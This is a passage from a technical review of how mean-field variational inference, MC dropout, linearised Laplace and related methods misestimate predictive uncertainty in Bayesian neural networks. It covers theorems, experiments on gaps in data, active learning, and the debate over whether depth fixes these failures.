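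### Is the approximation or the model to blame?

A convex variance isn't always an error, since exact Bayesian linear regression has one too. Foong and colleagues therefore supplemented the theorems with a comparison to accurate inference in the same kind of network. They used a data set with two inputs and clusters centred near (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the line between them passes through the origin. The network had 50 hidden units, and the references were 250,000 HMC samples and the infinite-width limit.

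Both references showed much more uncertainty near the origin than near the data. MFVI and MC dropout showed about the same uncertainty in the gap between the clusters as at the clusters. HMC used the same architecture and prior as MFVI, so the model can represent higher uncertainty in the gap, and MFVI's approximation removed it.

The failure also appeared on lines that Theorem 1 doesn't cover. In tests with five inputs and randomly placed clusters, MFVI and dropout were often more confident between the clusters than at them, while the infinite-width reference's uncertainty again peaked between them.

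An earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019), had traced the problem to the output weights. It compared three ways to fit a ReLU network to two clusters on a line. Applying MFVI to all the weights gave a convex variance, as did fixing the first layer by ordinary training and applying MFVI only to the output weights. Keeping the first layer fixed but using exact Bayesian linear regression for the output weights, which includes their correlations, produced the hump. The last two networks differ only in how they treat the output weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of that treatment.

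### Linearised Laplace

The same paper found that a much older method did better. Linearised Laplace fits the usual Laplace Gaussian, then treats the network's output as if it changed linearly with small changes in the weights. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and Σ the covariance matrix of the Laplace approximation. The predictive variance is then:

V[f(x)] ≈ g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

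The covariance matrix Σ includes the correlations between all pairs of weights, so uncertainty about one weight can cancel uncertainty about another at the data. On a noisy sine wave with a gap in the data, linearised Laplace and HMC were confident at the data and less confident in the gap. MFVI's error bars were about the same size in both places.

Foong, Li and colleagues then built a version of this check from real data. For each input variable in a data set, they sorted the points by that variable, removed the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. On the Naval data set, which covers naval propulsion plants, MFVI with one hidden layer had an average log-likelihood of 5.8 nats on ordinary random test sets and −385 in the gaps. Linearised Laplace scored 6.4 and −15.7. On the Energy data set, both methods scored −0.8 on ordinary test sets, but in the gaps MFVI fell to about −100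 and linearised Laplace only to −6.5. These figures are for networks with smooth tanh units, because the uncertainty from linearised Laplace jumped strangely with ReLUs. On the other seven data sets, the two methods performed about equally well.

The gap scores would be misleading on their own, because a method also needs to be confident where there is data. The researchers also drew weights directly from the same kind of Laplace Gaussian, without the linear approximation. This version scored 2.2 in the Naval gaps, far better than linearised Laplace, but only 3.2 on the ordinary test sets. Predictions that are too vague everywhere would produce that pattern, and on the sine wave the error bars were wide enough to fill the plot.

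The paper recommends linearised Laplace only for small networks, because this form of the method inverts a matrix with one row for every weight. Inverting it takes computing time that grows with the cube of the number of weights.

### Choosing data with bad uncertainty

In 2020, Foong and colleagues returned to Naval to test whether poor in-between uncertainty affects active learning, a practical task in which a model uses its own uncertainty to choose which points to label next. They chose Naval because they had already seen active learning with approximate BNNs fail on it, so the study explains a known failure but doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

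The data set has 11,934 points with 14 inputs, but most of its variation is along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others. Each model started with five randomly chosen points. The researchers trained it, added the point with the highest predictive variance, and retrained from scratch, repeating this until they had added 50 points. In separate runs for comparison, they added 50 points at random. They measured the root-mean-square error on held-out data, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. The table gives averages over 20 runs for networks with one hidden layer and for the matching infinite-width Gaussian process.

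| Method | Error with chosen points | Error with random points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| MFVI | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

With randomly chosen points, MFVI was nearly as accurate as the Gaussian process, so testing only accuracy on random data would have shown little difference between them. Choosing points by uncertainty instead cut the Gaussian process's error to a third but multiplied MFVI's by about six, leaving its predictions hardly better than a constant guess.

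The locations of the chosen points help explain the errors. The Gaussian process chose points from every cluster, especially from the edges. MFVI chose none from many clusters, including all those closest to the origin, and too many from clusters far away. By the end, its uncertainty was lowest at inner clusters it had never sampled and highest at outer clusters it had sampled heavily. We would expect this from a method that can't represent in-between uncertainty.

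Theorem 1 doesn't fully explain this, however. Foong and colleagues extend the bound to a box centred on the origin by summing the variances at its corners. A box in 14 dimensions has 16,384 corners, so if the standard deviation is 0.1 at each one, the bound still allows up to 12.8 inside the box, which is no real restriction. They suggest that the theorem is a symptom of a broader problem, and the points selected using MFVI support this.

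Dropout failed differently. It sometimes chose points near the origin, but its uncertainty stayed high around clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept sampling them.

The only reference in this study was the Gaussian process, because running HMC after every new point would have taken too long. The networks had 50 hidden units, so their finite width could account for a small part of the difference. Finite width is unlikely to explain an error more than 20 times as large, given how closely HMC and the Gaussian process agreed on the two-cluster problem.

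### Does uncertainty shrink as data accumulate?

Dropout's behaviour on Naval fits an earlier criticism that its epistemic uncertainty need not fall as data accumulate. By contrast, for the line through the origin in the previous section, exact inference gives the slope a variance of 0.2 after one observation at x = 2 and about 0.00025 after a thousand observations there.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that standard dropout training can't distinguish a dataset from one that contains a thousand identical copies of each observation. The training objective is the average loss over the data plus a regulariser. The copies leave the average unchanged, so the best weights are unchanged too. If the dropout rate also stays the same, so does the spread of the predictions.

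They worked through an even simpler case, in which a network estimates the mean of some numbers by adding up d weights. Dropout keeps each weight with probability κ. The best solution gives every weight the same value, and the resulting mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction satisfy:

σ/μ = √((1 − κ)/(dκ))

With ten weights and κ = 0.5, the ratio of dropout's standard deviation to its predicted mean is about 0.32. A predicted mean of 2 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.63, however many observations there are. The standard deviation can shrink to zero only if the predicted mean does too. By contrast, with a noise variance of 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on the mean, the exact posterior standard deviation is 0.30 after ten observations and 0.01 after 10,000.

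This error can lead a model to make bad decisions. Suppose one slot machine pays out half the time and another slightly more often. On each turn, a player draws one set of predictions from the approximate posterior and chooses the machine that looks better. With better posterior approximations, the expected loss from wrong choices grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of turns. Dropout, however, always has some chance of switching off every unit used to estimate the better machine's payout. If each machine has two units and the dropout rate is 0.5, this happens on a quarter of turns, and the player then chooses the worse machine at least half the time, so at least one turn in eight is a mistake no matter how long the game lasts.

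Osband and colleagues found the same weakness in a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. When they added data, the spread of dropout's predictions did not converge.

Supporters of dropout reply that users should not hold its settings fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had already acknowledged that with a fixed rate a network can remove its epistemic uncertainty only by setting its weights to zero, which would ruin the fit. Their method learns the rate during training. The objective includes a term that pulls the rate towards 0.5. Because the strength of this term is divided by the number of data points, copying the data set now changes the objective, and the data increasingly determine the rate as the data set grows.

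One test of dropout with a learned rate used noisy points from a straight line. As the data set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. The method therefore passes the basic check that uncertainty should shrink with more data. But exact inference for a straight line would cut the epistemic standard deviation about 32-fold over that range, and a downward trend doesn't show that dropout's uncertainty shrinks as fast. Osband and colleagues similarly object that the method has no guarantee about how fast it converges or how far it is from exact inference.

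Changing only the regulariser is a weaker remedy. Foong and colleagues note that interpreting dropout as variational inference with a fixed prior requires the regulariser to shrink as the data set grows. This answers the argument about duplicated data as stated, but in the example with d weights the regulariser doesn't appear in the ratio σ/μ, so shrinking it can't make the prediction relatively more certain. On Naval, Foong and colleagues set the regulariser as the theory requires and kept the dropout rate at 0.05, and dropout still gave uncertain predictions for clusters it had sampled many times.

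### Do the predictions respond to the data?

MFVI can fail an even more basic check in very wide networks, where the exact posterior is close to that of a Gaussian process fitted to the data. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that under certain conditions the best mean-field approximation approaches the prior instead, so its predictions are almost the same as if there had been no data.

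The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth, with a fixed data set and Gaussian noise of constant variance. The prior is scaled so that the infinite-width limit exists. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning φ(−a) = −φ(a), as with tanh. "Best" here means the highest possible ELBO, so the result doesn't depend on the optimiser.

The proof weighs the cost of fitting the data against the benefit. Take a network with one hidden layer of M units and no output bias:

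f(x) = (1/√M) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(aᵢ(x))

Under the prior every weight has a mean of zero, and since φ is odd, each unit's average output is zero too. To move the average prediction away from zero, the approximation must shift the means of both the input weights and the output weights. The KL divergence from the prior includes half the sum of the squares of these shifts. For a single input x, Coker and colleagues derive the limit:

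|E[f(x)]| ≤ ⅔ · √((1 + x²)/M) · KL

A given change in the average prediction therefore requires a KL divergence that grows at least in proportion to √M. But the best approximation must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its KL divergence can't exceed the improvement in the expected log-likelihood. That improvement has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the width.

Suppose there are two observations, y = −1 at x = −1 and y = 1 at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.1. A tanh network of this kind has a prior variance of at most 1, because each unit's output lies between −1 and 1. The prior's expected squared error is therefore at most 2 per observation. Dividing by twice the noise variance gives 10 nats each, so the KL divergence can be at most 20 nats. With 100 units, the formula limits the average prediction at x = 1 to about 1.9, which is above the observed value of 1 and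 so doesn't prevent the network from fitting the data. The limit falls below the observed value with 10,000 units, to 0.19, and with a million units it is 0.019.

A separate bound of this kind shows that the variance also returns to its prior value. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood part of the ELBO depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions. As both approach their prior values, the possible improvement in fit and the KL divergence fall to zero.

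Coker and colleagues say their bounds are too loose to be useful at the widths people normally train, but in experiments the effect appears at much smaller widths than the bounds imply. With two observations at −1 and 1, tanh networks with more than about 1,000 units had average predictions within roughly 0.01 of zero. The error of tanh networks also rose with width on two real data sets.

ReLU isn't an odd function, and the theorem doesn't extend to it. The researchers built a data set on which the best mean-field approximation for a ReLU network stays away from the prior however wide the network is, and confirmed that a network with about four million units could model it. On the original two observations, however, the ReLU network's predictions still looked much like the prior. Wider networks fitted the data worse in all the experiments, with either activation function, but it is unclear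 whether this happens for ReLU because the approximation returns to the prior.

This failure differs from the missing hump because the mean-field family does contain approximations that fit the data, such as very narrow Gaussians around the weights of an ordinarily trained network of any width. These score poorly on the ELBO because their KL divergence from the prior is large. A different objective could therefore help here, but it can't produce the missing hump in a network with one hidden layer.

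### Passing a check

Passing one of these checks is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose the exact standard deviation is 0.1 at the data and 1 in the gap, while an approximation gives 0.1 and 0.2. The approximation passes a check for in-between uncertainty because it is less certain in the gap than at the data, but its overconfidence ratio in the gap is 5. To detect this overconfidence, the tester needs a reference posterior as well as a rule about which value should be larger.

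A method can also pass one check and fail another. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), an earlier paper led by Osband, reported that bootstrapped networks could give reasonable uncertainty estimates with little computation. The bootstrap trains each network in an ensemble on a different random resample of the data. In the 2018 tests with growing data sets, the bootstrap behaved much better than dropout.

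Osband and colleagues then tried the resampling method on 11 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, where every target was zero except the last, which was 5. To the right of the data, the networks disagreed widely because some resamples contained the unusual point and others didn't. Far to the left, where there were also no data, they almost all predicted zero with near certainty. Resampling zeros only produces more zeros, so the method had no source of uncertainty in that region.

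As a remedy, Osband and colleagues added a different fixed random function to each network and trained the sum to fit the data. The networks then tend to agree near the data and disagree elsewhere. They proved that a version of this procedure draws exact posterior samples for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. They called this a sanity check and acknowledged that the result does not hold for neural networks.

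## Do these failures persist in deeper and larger networks?

The theorems about in-between uncertainty apply only to networks with one hidden layer, while most modern networks have many. Both sides of the 2020 dispute proved that depth can help. With a second hidden layer, independent Gaussian weights can give more uncertainty in a gap than at the data. The two groups disagreed about whether ordinary training finds such weights.

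### What a second hidden layer makes possible

With one hidden layer, the input to each hidden unit is a linear function of x, so it can't peak in a gap between two clusters. The input to a unit in a second hidden layer can approximate almost any function of x, including one that peaks in the gap.

Foong and colleagues generalized this in their Theorem 3, which covers any continuous mean function g(x) and any continuous, non-negative variance function h(x) on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any tolerance, there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers, and a mean-field distribution over its weights, for which the output mean and variance are within that tolerance of g and h at every input in the set. The same holds for MC dropout if it doesn't drop the inputs.

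The mean-field construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. If their inputs are a₁(x) and a₂(x), the output is:

f(x) = w₁ψ(a₁(x)) + w₂ψ(a₂(x)) + b

1. Give the weights before these units tiny variances, so that a₁ and a₂ barely change from one sample to the next. If the first hidden layer is wide enough, a₁ and a₂ can then follow any continuous functions.
2. Set a₁(x) close to g(x) minus the minimum of g, b close to that minimum, and w₁ close to 1. These terms add up to g(x). Subtracting the minimum keeps a₁ from going negative, where the ReLU would cut it off.
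3. Set a₂(x) close to √h(x), and give w₂ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This term adds h(x) to the variance and nothing to the mean.

If the standard deviation should be 0.1 at two clusters and 1 between them, a₂ rises from 0.1 to 1 in the gap, and each draw of w₂ scales this hump up or down. The mean and variance are then right at every input, but every sampled function differs from the mean by a multiple of the same curve. None can rise above the mean on one side of the gap and dip below it on the other, as functions from an exact posterior might. Foong and colleagues note that the theorem covers only the mean and variance, not covariances between outputs or other features of the distribution.

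The dropout construction shows how little we may learn from the variance. It creates variance with two identical units whose output weights are 1 and −1, so they cancel unless dropout switches off exactly one of them. With a dropout rate of 0.05, they cancel on 90.5% of passes. For a standard deviation of 1, each unit must output about 3.2, so the other passes are about 3.2 above or below the mean.

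The theorem fails at any depth if dropout is also applied to the inputs. In a network with a single input variable and a dropout rate of p, a fraction p of the passes drop the input, so their output doesn't depend on it. Foong and colleagues show that if the standard deviation is below s at two input values, the mean predictions there can differ by at most 2s√(2/p). With s = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the limit is 0.4, so the network can't confidently predict very different values at the two points.

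Farquhar and colleagues extended the result from the mean and variance to the whole predictive density at each input. In the construction for their Proposition 4, one unit in the first hidden layer ignores the input and carries a random number Z from a standard Gaussian, while the others pass on the input almost unchanged. The rest of the network converts Z into a prediction with the target distribution. Suppose the exact predictive gives a 30% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be below 12 degrees. A standard Gaussian is below −0.52 with the same probability, so the network must convert −0.52 into 12. Matching every percentile can reproduce a density of almost any shape, even one with two peaks. The target density must be finite and above zero everywhere, and the second hidden layer may need to be extremely wide.

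Farquhar and colleagues also gave a more intuitive reason to expect depth to help. The tent-shaped functions in the previous section needed correlated weights, and multiplying independent weights creates correlations. If a, b and u are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the products au and bu have a correlation of about 0.44 because they share u. Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a linear network with at least three layers of independent weights, any two entries of the overall input-output matrix can be correlated. They extended this result, near a given input, to networks with activation functions such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

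### Does training find these solutions?

None of these proofs shows that maximising the ELBO leads to a good approximation, as both groups acknowledge. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their construction may need very wide layers and very small weight variances, both of which can make the ELBO very low. A weight whose standard deviation is a hundredth of its prior's adds at least 4.1 nats to the KL divergence. If all 2,500 weights between two layers of 50 units were that narrow, they would add more than 10,000 nats. Training may therefore produce a solution with larger weight variances and no hump.

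Foong and colleagues first trained networks with two hidden layers solely to match a target mean and variance, and the MFVI and dropout families could both fit a hump. They then trained networks in the usual way on the earlier two-cluster data set, using one to ten hidden layers of 50 units. They varied the prior's weight variances with depth to keep the prior standard deviation of the output at the clusters between 10 and 15.

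The overconfidence ratio was calculated against the infinite-width reference at 300 points along the line through the clusters. It was often around ten between the clusters for both MFVI and dropout, while both methods were somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Adding layers didn't fix either error. HMC confirmed the reference only for one and two hidden layers, and the infinite-width limit may be less accurate for a network with ten layers of 50 units.

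The size of the error depended on the prior. With a much narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially in deep networks.

In an experiment with two hidden layers, Foong and colleagues started from weight distributions that already matched the reference's mean and variance, including the hump. They gradually replaced the matching objective with the ordinary one, then trained for another 100,000 steps on the ordinary objective alone. The hump disappeared for both MFVI and dropout. A poor starting point can't fully explain the training failure, so they concluded that the objective is at least partly responsible. The experiment doesn't rule out another solution with both a hump and a high ELBO.

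Depth had a more mixed effect on the Naval data, where each model used its own uncertainty to choose 50 training points. The table gives the average error over 20 runs, with the error for randomly chosen points in brackets.

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process | MFVI | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.22) |
| 2 | 0.04 (0.13) | 0.46 (0.23) | 0.36 (0.35) |
| 3 | 0.04 (0.15) | 0.35 (0.28) | 0.38 (0.43) |
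| 4 | 0.05 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.32) | 0.45 (0.47) |

With four hidden layers, MFVI's choices were no longer worse than random ones. Part of the gap closed because MFVI's error with random points rose from 0.15 to 0.32, which weakens the evidence that depth helps. Its choices still gave six times the error of the Gaussian process's choices. Foong and colleagues found that the problem was less severe in deeper networks, although MFVI still chose too many points far from the origin.

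### Objections about classes, dimensions and scale

Farquhar and colleagues raised several objections to drawing wider conclusions from this work. Most of them concern Theorem 1, the limit on mean-field variance in networks with one hidden layer, so they don't explain the failures in deeper networks.

The theorem limits the variance of a classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into class probabilities, but not the variance of its class decisions. Suppose a two-class model chooses the first class when a single logit is positive. If the logit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the gap, half the sampled networks choose each class, so the decision is as uncertain as possible despite the small variance. But the variance matters when the mean is far from zero. With a mean of 2, almost every sampled network chooses the first class if the standard deviation is 0.1, but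 only about 75% do if it is 3. Foong and colleagues tested only regression, so their experiments don't show how often losing logit variance would make a classifier's uncertainty estimates worse.

Another objection is that the theorem's bound loosens as the number of inputs grows. The bound on the variance inside a box is the sum of the variances at its corners, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners. The variance inside could therefore be 1,024 times the average at the corners, and the standard deviation 32 times as large. With many inputs, the theorem doesn't rule out in-between uncertainty even for one hidden layer, but training may still not produce it. On Naval, the bound was too loose to matter, yet MFVI with one hidden layer still missed the inner clusters.

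The theorem also covers only special line segments, so shifting or rotating the data can move a gap to where the theorem no longer applies. Foong and colleagues had addressed this with their randomly placed clusters in five dimensions. With three hidden layers, as with one, MFVI and dropout gave too little uncertainty in the gaps, and sometimes gave as much uncertainty at the data as between the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as evidence about small models.

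Their objection about scale is harder to answer. They note that the largest experiment had only 55 training points and four layers of 50 units. They also found that MFVI doesn't perform particularly well on relatively small regression tasks, so both groups agree about the setting that Foong and colleagues tested. Neither experiments that small nor the existence proofs can establish what happens in a large image classifier, so the claim that larger networks avoid the problem needs its own evidence.

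### The three-layer counterexample

Farquhar and colleagues gave an example of a deeper mean-field network that does show in-between uncertainty. They generated 1,500 noisy points from a sine wave, half with x between −2 and −1.4 and half with x between 1 and 1.8. A network with one hidden layer showed almost no extra uncertainty in the gap. A network with three layers of 100 leaky ReLU units showed much more, though still less than HMC. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the example and calls the in-between uncertainty significant, though still less than HMC's.

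For the three-layer network, the researchers considered temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and chose 65 to balance the prior against the data. Standard Bayesian inference uses a temperature of 1, as Foong and colleagues did. The list of settings omits how the temperature enters the training objective. Under one common definition, it divides only the log-likelihood, so the 1,500 points would count as about 23. Under another, it divides the log prior too, which in a linear model with Gaussian noise multiplies the standard deviation of MFVI's predictions by about eight. Either change alters the posterior that MFVI approximates and tends to widen the predictions.

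Farquhar and colleagues also used a different prior from the one in the experiments with one to ten layers, with a standard Gaussian for each weight. If the biases had the same prior, the calculation in the section on reference posteriors gives the three-layer network an output standard deviation of at least 350 at the origin, for data that lie roughly between −1 and 1. With a prior that wide, a hump may appear in the gap and still be far too small.

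Farquhar and colleagues describe the example, which came from a single training run, as a demonstration that in-between uncertainty is possible. It does show that a training procedure can find a hump in a deep mean-field network, but not that MFVI at the standard temperature would find one, or that the hump would be the right size.

A later analysis by Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, helps explain why a high temperature might be useful here. They compared MFVI with the exact posterior in linear regression and proved that when the prior has the same variance in every direction, MFVI's average predictive variance at the training inputs is never below the exact value. If MFVI overestimates predictive variance in some directions, it must underestimate it in others.

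Suppose a model has two inputs that were always equal in the training data, and a standard Gaussian prior on both weights. If the data add 10 to every entry of the inverse covariance matrix of the weights, the variances are:

| Test input | Exact variance | MFVI variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.182 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.182 |

MFVI's variance is almost twice the exact value at (1, 1), where there are data, and 11 times too small at (1, −1), a direction the data don't cover. Foong and colleagues found the same combination of errors in deep networks. Raising the temperature increases the error at (1, 1) and reduces the error at (1, −1). Odgers and colleagues tested models with 500 fixed basis functions on real regression data, and found that temperatures below 1 best matched the exact predictions on ordinary test points. Test points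 unlike the training data always needed a higher temperature, often above 1. A temperature chosen to produce a good hump may therefore make the predictions worse where there are data.

### Evidence since 2021

Later studies give reasons to doubt that size alone solves the problem. Coker and colleagues' theorem that very wide networks return to the prior applies to tanh networks of any depth, which Proposition 4 also covers. The ELBO can therefore rank an approximation that ignores the data above the good ones that depth makes possible.

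It is unclear whether depth slows this return to the prior. For the guarantee to hold as the data set grows, the width must grow faster than N^(L+1), where N is the number of observations and L the number of hidden layers. If N doubles, the width must grow more than fourfold with one hidden layer and more than sixteenfold with three. Coker and colleagues say that this difference may come from a loose proof rather than a real benefit of depth.

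Odgers and colleagues also found that more parameters worsened the fit. When they fitted a curve with 16 basis functions, MFVI nearly matched the exact posterior, but with 1,024 its uncertainty at the data was far too large. They saw a similar increase when they widened a two-layer neural network from 16 units to 512. They call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns width, so it doesn't refute the argument that depth helps.

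Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks with one to six hidden layers of 20 units to 500 points from a noisy curve. As they added layers to ReLU networks, MFVI's predictions generally became more accurate and its intervals covered the true function more reliably, while HMC's predictions became worse. But they scored both methods against the true function, so the improvement doesn't show that MFVI came closer to the exact posterior. They suggest that HMC may not have explored the deeper networks' posteriors properly, in which case it couldn't serve as a reference for those networks.

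Variational inference can preserve in-between uncertainty in a network with more than one hidden layer if the approximating family is richer than mean-field. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) compared several families, including mean-field, on data with a gap, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Global inducing points, a method that includes correlations between layers, came closest to HMC and gave good uncertainty in the gap. The richer family therefore still helped in a network with a second layer, at least at this size.

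Some studies run HMC on much larger networks that classify images. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from such studies that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from the reference posterior. This is evidence that large networks don't make every approximation accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of depth or test for in-between uncertainty.

### A test that could settle the dispute

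A decisive experiment would vary depth and keep everything else in the comparison fixed. MFVI and HMC would use the same data, the same prior and a temperature of 1, and the prior would give outputs of a similar scale at every depth. If depth makes MFVI faithful, the overconfidence ratio should approach 1 both in the gap and at the data as the network gets deeper. Starting some runs from a solution that already matches HMC would help show whether any remaining error comes from the optimiser or the ELBO.

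Researchers could then increase the width, the number of inputs and the amount of data one at a time, since the 2020 experiments differed in all three. For classifiers, they would need to compare class probabilities as well as logits. For networks too large for HMC to converge, they could use simulation-based calibration to check MFVI's output in the gap, though the repeated fits would take a lot of compute at ImageNet scale.

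## What does a distance between weight distributions reveal?

Comparing distributions over a BNN's weights is useful even though its users care only about its predictions. Variational inference minimises a KL divergence between such distributions, so that divergence measures how well the method achieved its objective. Comparing weight distributions also makes it possible to separate the error introduced by assuming independent weights from the effects of the optimiser, the prior and the data.

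Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about how much an approximation loses by treating weights as independent. As Foong and colleagues recount in their talk, David MacKay rejected independent weights in 1992 because the posterior correlations were strong. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp replied a year later that the size of the loss wasn't clear, because variational training would try to find weights for which assuming independence does little harm. In 2020, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the exact posterior contains such weights, and whether they are easier to find in deep networks.

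### Measuring the cost of independence

The test used 500 training points from "two moons", a classification task with two input variables in which the classes form interlocking half-circles. The networks had one to ten hidden layers, with the width adjusted so that each network had about 1,000 weights. Farquhar and colleagues combined these depths with ReLU, two leaky versions that multiply negative values by 0.5 or 0.95, and no activation function at all, which makes the network linear.

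1. Train the network with MFVI, and start an HMC chain at the solution.
2. Discard the first 10,000 steps, then collect 1,000 samples with 100 leapfrog steps between them.
3. Fit mixtures of one to four Gaussians to the samples, choose the number of components with a criterion that penalises extra ones, and keep only the dominant component. This Gaussian, q_full, includes correlations between all the weights.
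4. Construct a second Gaussian, q_diag, with the same mean but independent weights.
5. Measure how much worse q_diag is, and average the result over 20 chains with different random seeds.

They measured the difference in two ways:

E_W = W(p, q_diag) − W(p, q_full)

E_KL = KL(q_full ‖ q_diag)

Here p is the posterior, represented by the HMC samples. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass can move to turn one distribution into the other.

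Suppose there are only two weights, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The independent Gaussian gives each weight the variance it has when the other weight is fixed, which is 1 − ρ². The KL error is then:

E_KL = ρ²/(1 − ρ²) + ½ ln(1 − ρ²)

The error, measured as the KL divergence from q_full to q_diag, is about 0.19 nats at a correlation of 0.5 and about 3.4 nats at 0.9. MFVI minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from q_diag to q_full, which is only 0.83 nats at 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues describe their version as a worst-case loss of information.

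For every activation function tested, both errors were large in shallow networks and almost disappeared in deep ones. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that even narrow deep networks have posterior modes, or peaks, in which the weights are approximately independent.

### Weaknesses in the design

Every chain started at an MFVI solution, so HMC explored a region that training had already selected, perhaps because a distribution with independent weights fits the posterior well there. This is a reasonable way to test whether such regions exist, but other regions might have strong correlations and contain far more of the posterior probability. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one of many modes and that starting every run from the same point makes their error bars too narrow.

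The deeper networks also had narrower layers, because the number of weights was fixed at 1,000. With that many weights, a network with one hidden layer has a few hundred units, while a network with ten has about ten units in each layer. Other studies, discussed in the previous two sections, found that MFVI gets worse as layers get wider, so some of the improvement may have come from the narrower layers rather than the added depth.

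There were also few samples for so many weights. A covariance matrix for 1,000 weights has about 500,000 separate entries. Even if the weights were independent, chance correlations in 2,000 samples would let the other 999 weights account for about half the variance of any one weight. With 1,000 samples, they could account for all of it. The covariance matrix would then have no inverse unless the fitting procedure added something to the variances, in which case the KL error would depend partly on what it added.

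Wasserstein distances have a similar problem. Two independent sets of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions would typically be more than 40 apart, although the true distance between the distributions is zero. Subtracting one distance from another, as E_W does, should cancel much of this error. Small samples alone probably didn't create the downward trend, since the numbers of weights and samples were about the same at every depth, but they make the size of the errors hard to interpret.

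HMC may also have failed in the deepest ReLU networks. The test accuracy of its samples fell from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 92.7% with seven and 74.6% with ten, so Farquhar and colleagues treat the deeper results as less reliable. If most of a network's ReLU units are switched off, many of its weights have no effect on the output. Their posterior is the same as the prior, under which the weights are independent, so a low error could mean that those weights are unused. This can't explain the whole result, because the leaky networks with a factor of 0.5 still had 99.5% accuracy at ten layers, and their errors also fell.

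### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose the experiment's measurements were perfect. A theorem called the data processing inequality determines what they would imply about predictions. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, apply it to two distributions over the weights of the same network. Write q_θ and p_θ for the distributions over weights, and q_f and p_f for the distributions over functions that they produce. Then:

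KL(q_f ‖ p_f) ≤ KL(q_θ ‖ p_θ)

The weights determine the function, but many weight settings may give the same function. Seeing only a sample's function therefore can't make it easier to tell which of two distributions the sample came from than seeing its weights. If every weight setting gives a different function, the divergence between the weight distributions equals the divergence between the function distributions.

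Because of this inequality, a small KL divergence between weight distributions guarantees similar predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most √(KL/2). If an approximation is 0.02 nats from the posterior, its probability for any class at any input is within 0.1 of the exact one. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy.

The divergence must be small for the whole network. Divergences add up over independent groups of weights, so 500 separate pairs with a correlation of only 0.1 have a total KL error of about 2.5 nats. An error that looks negligible beside those of shallow networks could still be too large to guarantee anything. Since Farquhar and colleagues compared two Gaussians, even an error of zero would show only that correlations don't matter within the Gaussian family, and the exact posterior might not be close to any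 Gaussian.

### Close probabilities but wrong variances

The guarantee covers probabilities, but not means or variances, which can depend heavily on rare, extreme values. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the approximation is a standard Gaussian and the exact posterior is a Student t distribution, which has a similar centre but heavier tails. The KL divergence stays below 0.12 nats, yet the exact variance can be as large as we like. With 2.1 degrees of freedom, the variance is 21, so the approximation's standard deviation is 4.6 times too small.

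The mean can be just as far off. Huggins and colleagues prove that the approximate mean can be any number of the exact distribution's standard deviations from the exact mean, even when the divergence is below 0.9 nats. In one of their examples, the exact distribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, while the approximate mean is 24. For comparison, they report that the divergence from a variational approximation to the exact posterior can easily range from 1 nat to nearly 500.

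They recommend bounding the Wasserstein distance instead. If this distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε, and so do the standard deviations of each weight. The bound can also limit errors in predictions. If moving the weights by one unit never moves the prediction by more than C, the two predictive distributions are at most Cε apart. In a neural network, however, no single value of C works for all of weight space, because weights in different layers multiply one another, and a small change in one weight can have an arbitrarily large effect if the others are large.

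The Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the weights. If we rewrite a model so that every weight is twice as large but the functions are the same, the distance doubles. The KL divergence doesn't change under this or any other smooth, reversible change of variables. A drop in E_W from one depth to another could therefore partly reflect a change in the scale of the weights.

### Large distances with identical predictions

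The inequality gives no guarantee in the other direction. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and a prior that treats them alike, the posterior contains 50! copies of the same region, one for each ordering of the units. Suppose an approximation matches the posterior's shape on one copy, multiplied by 50! so that its total probability is one, and is zero everywhere else. Then q/p equals 50! wherever q is positive, and the divergence is:

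KL(q ‖ p) = ln 50! ≈ 148 nats

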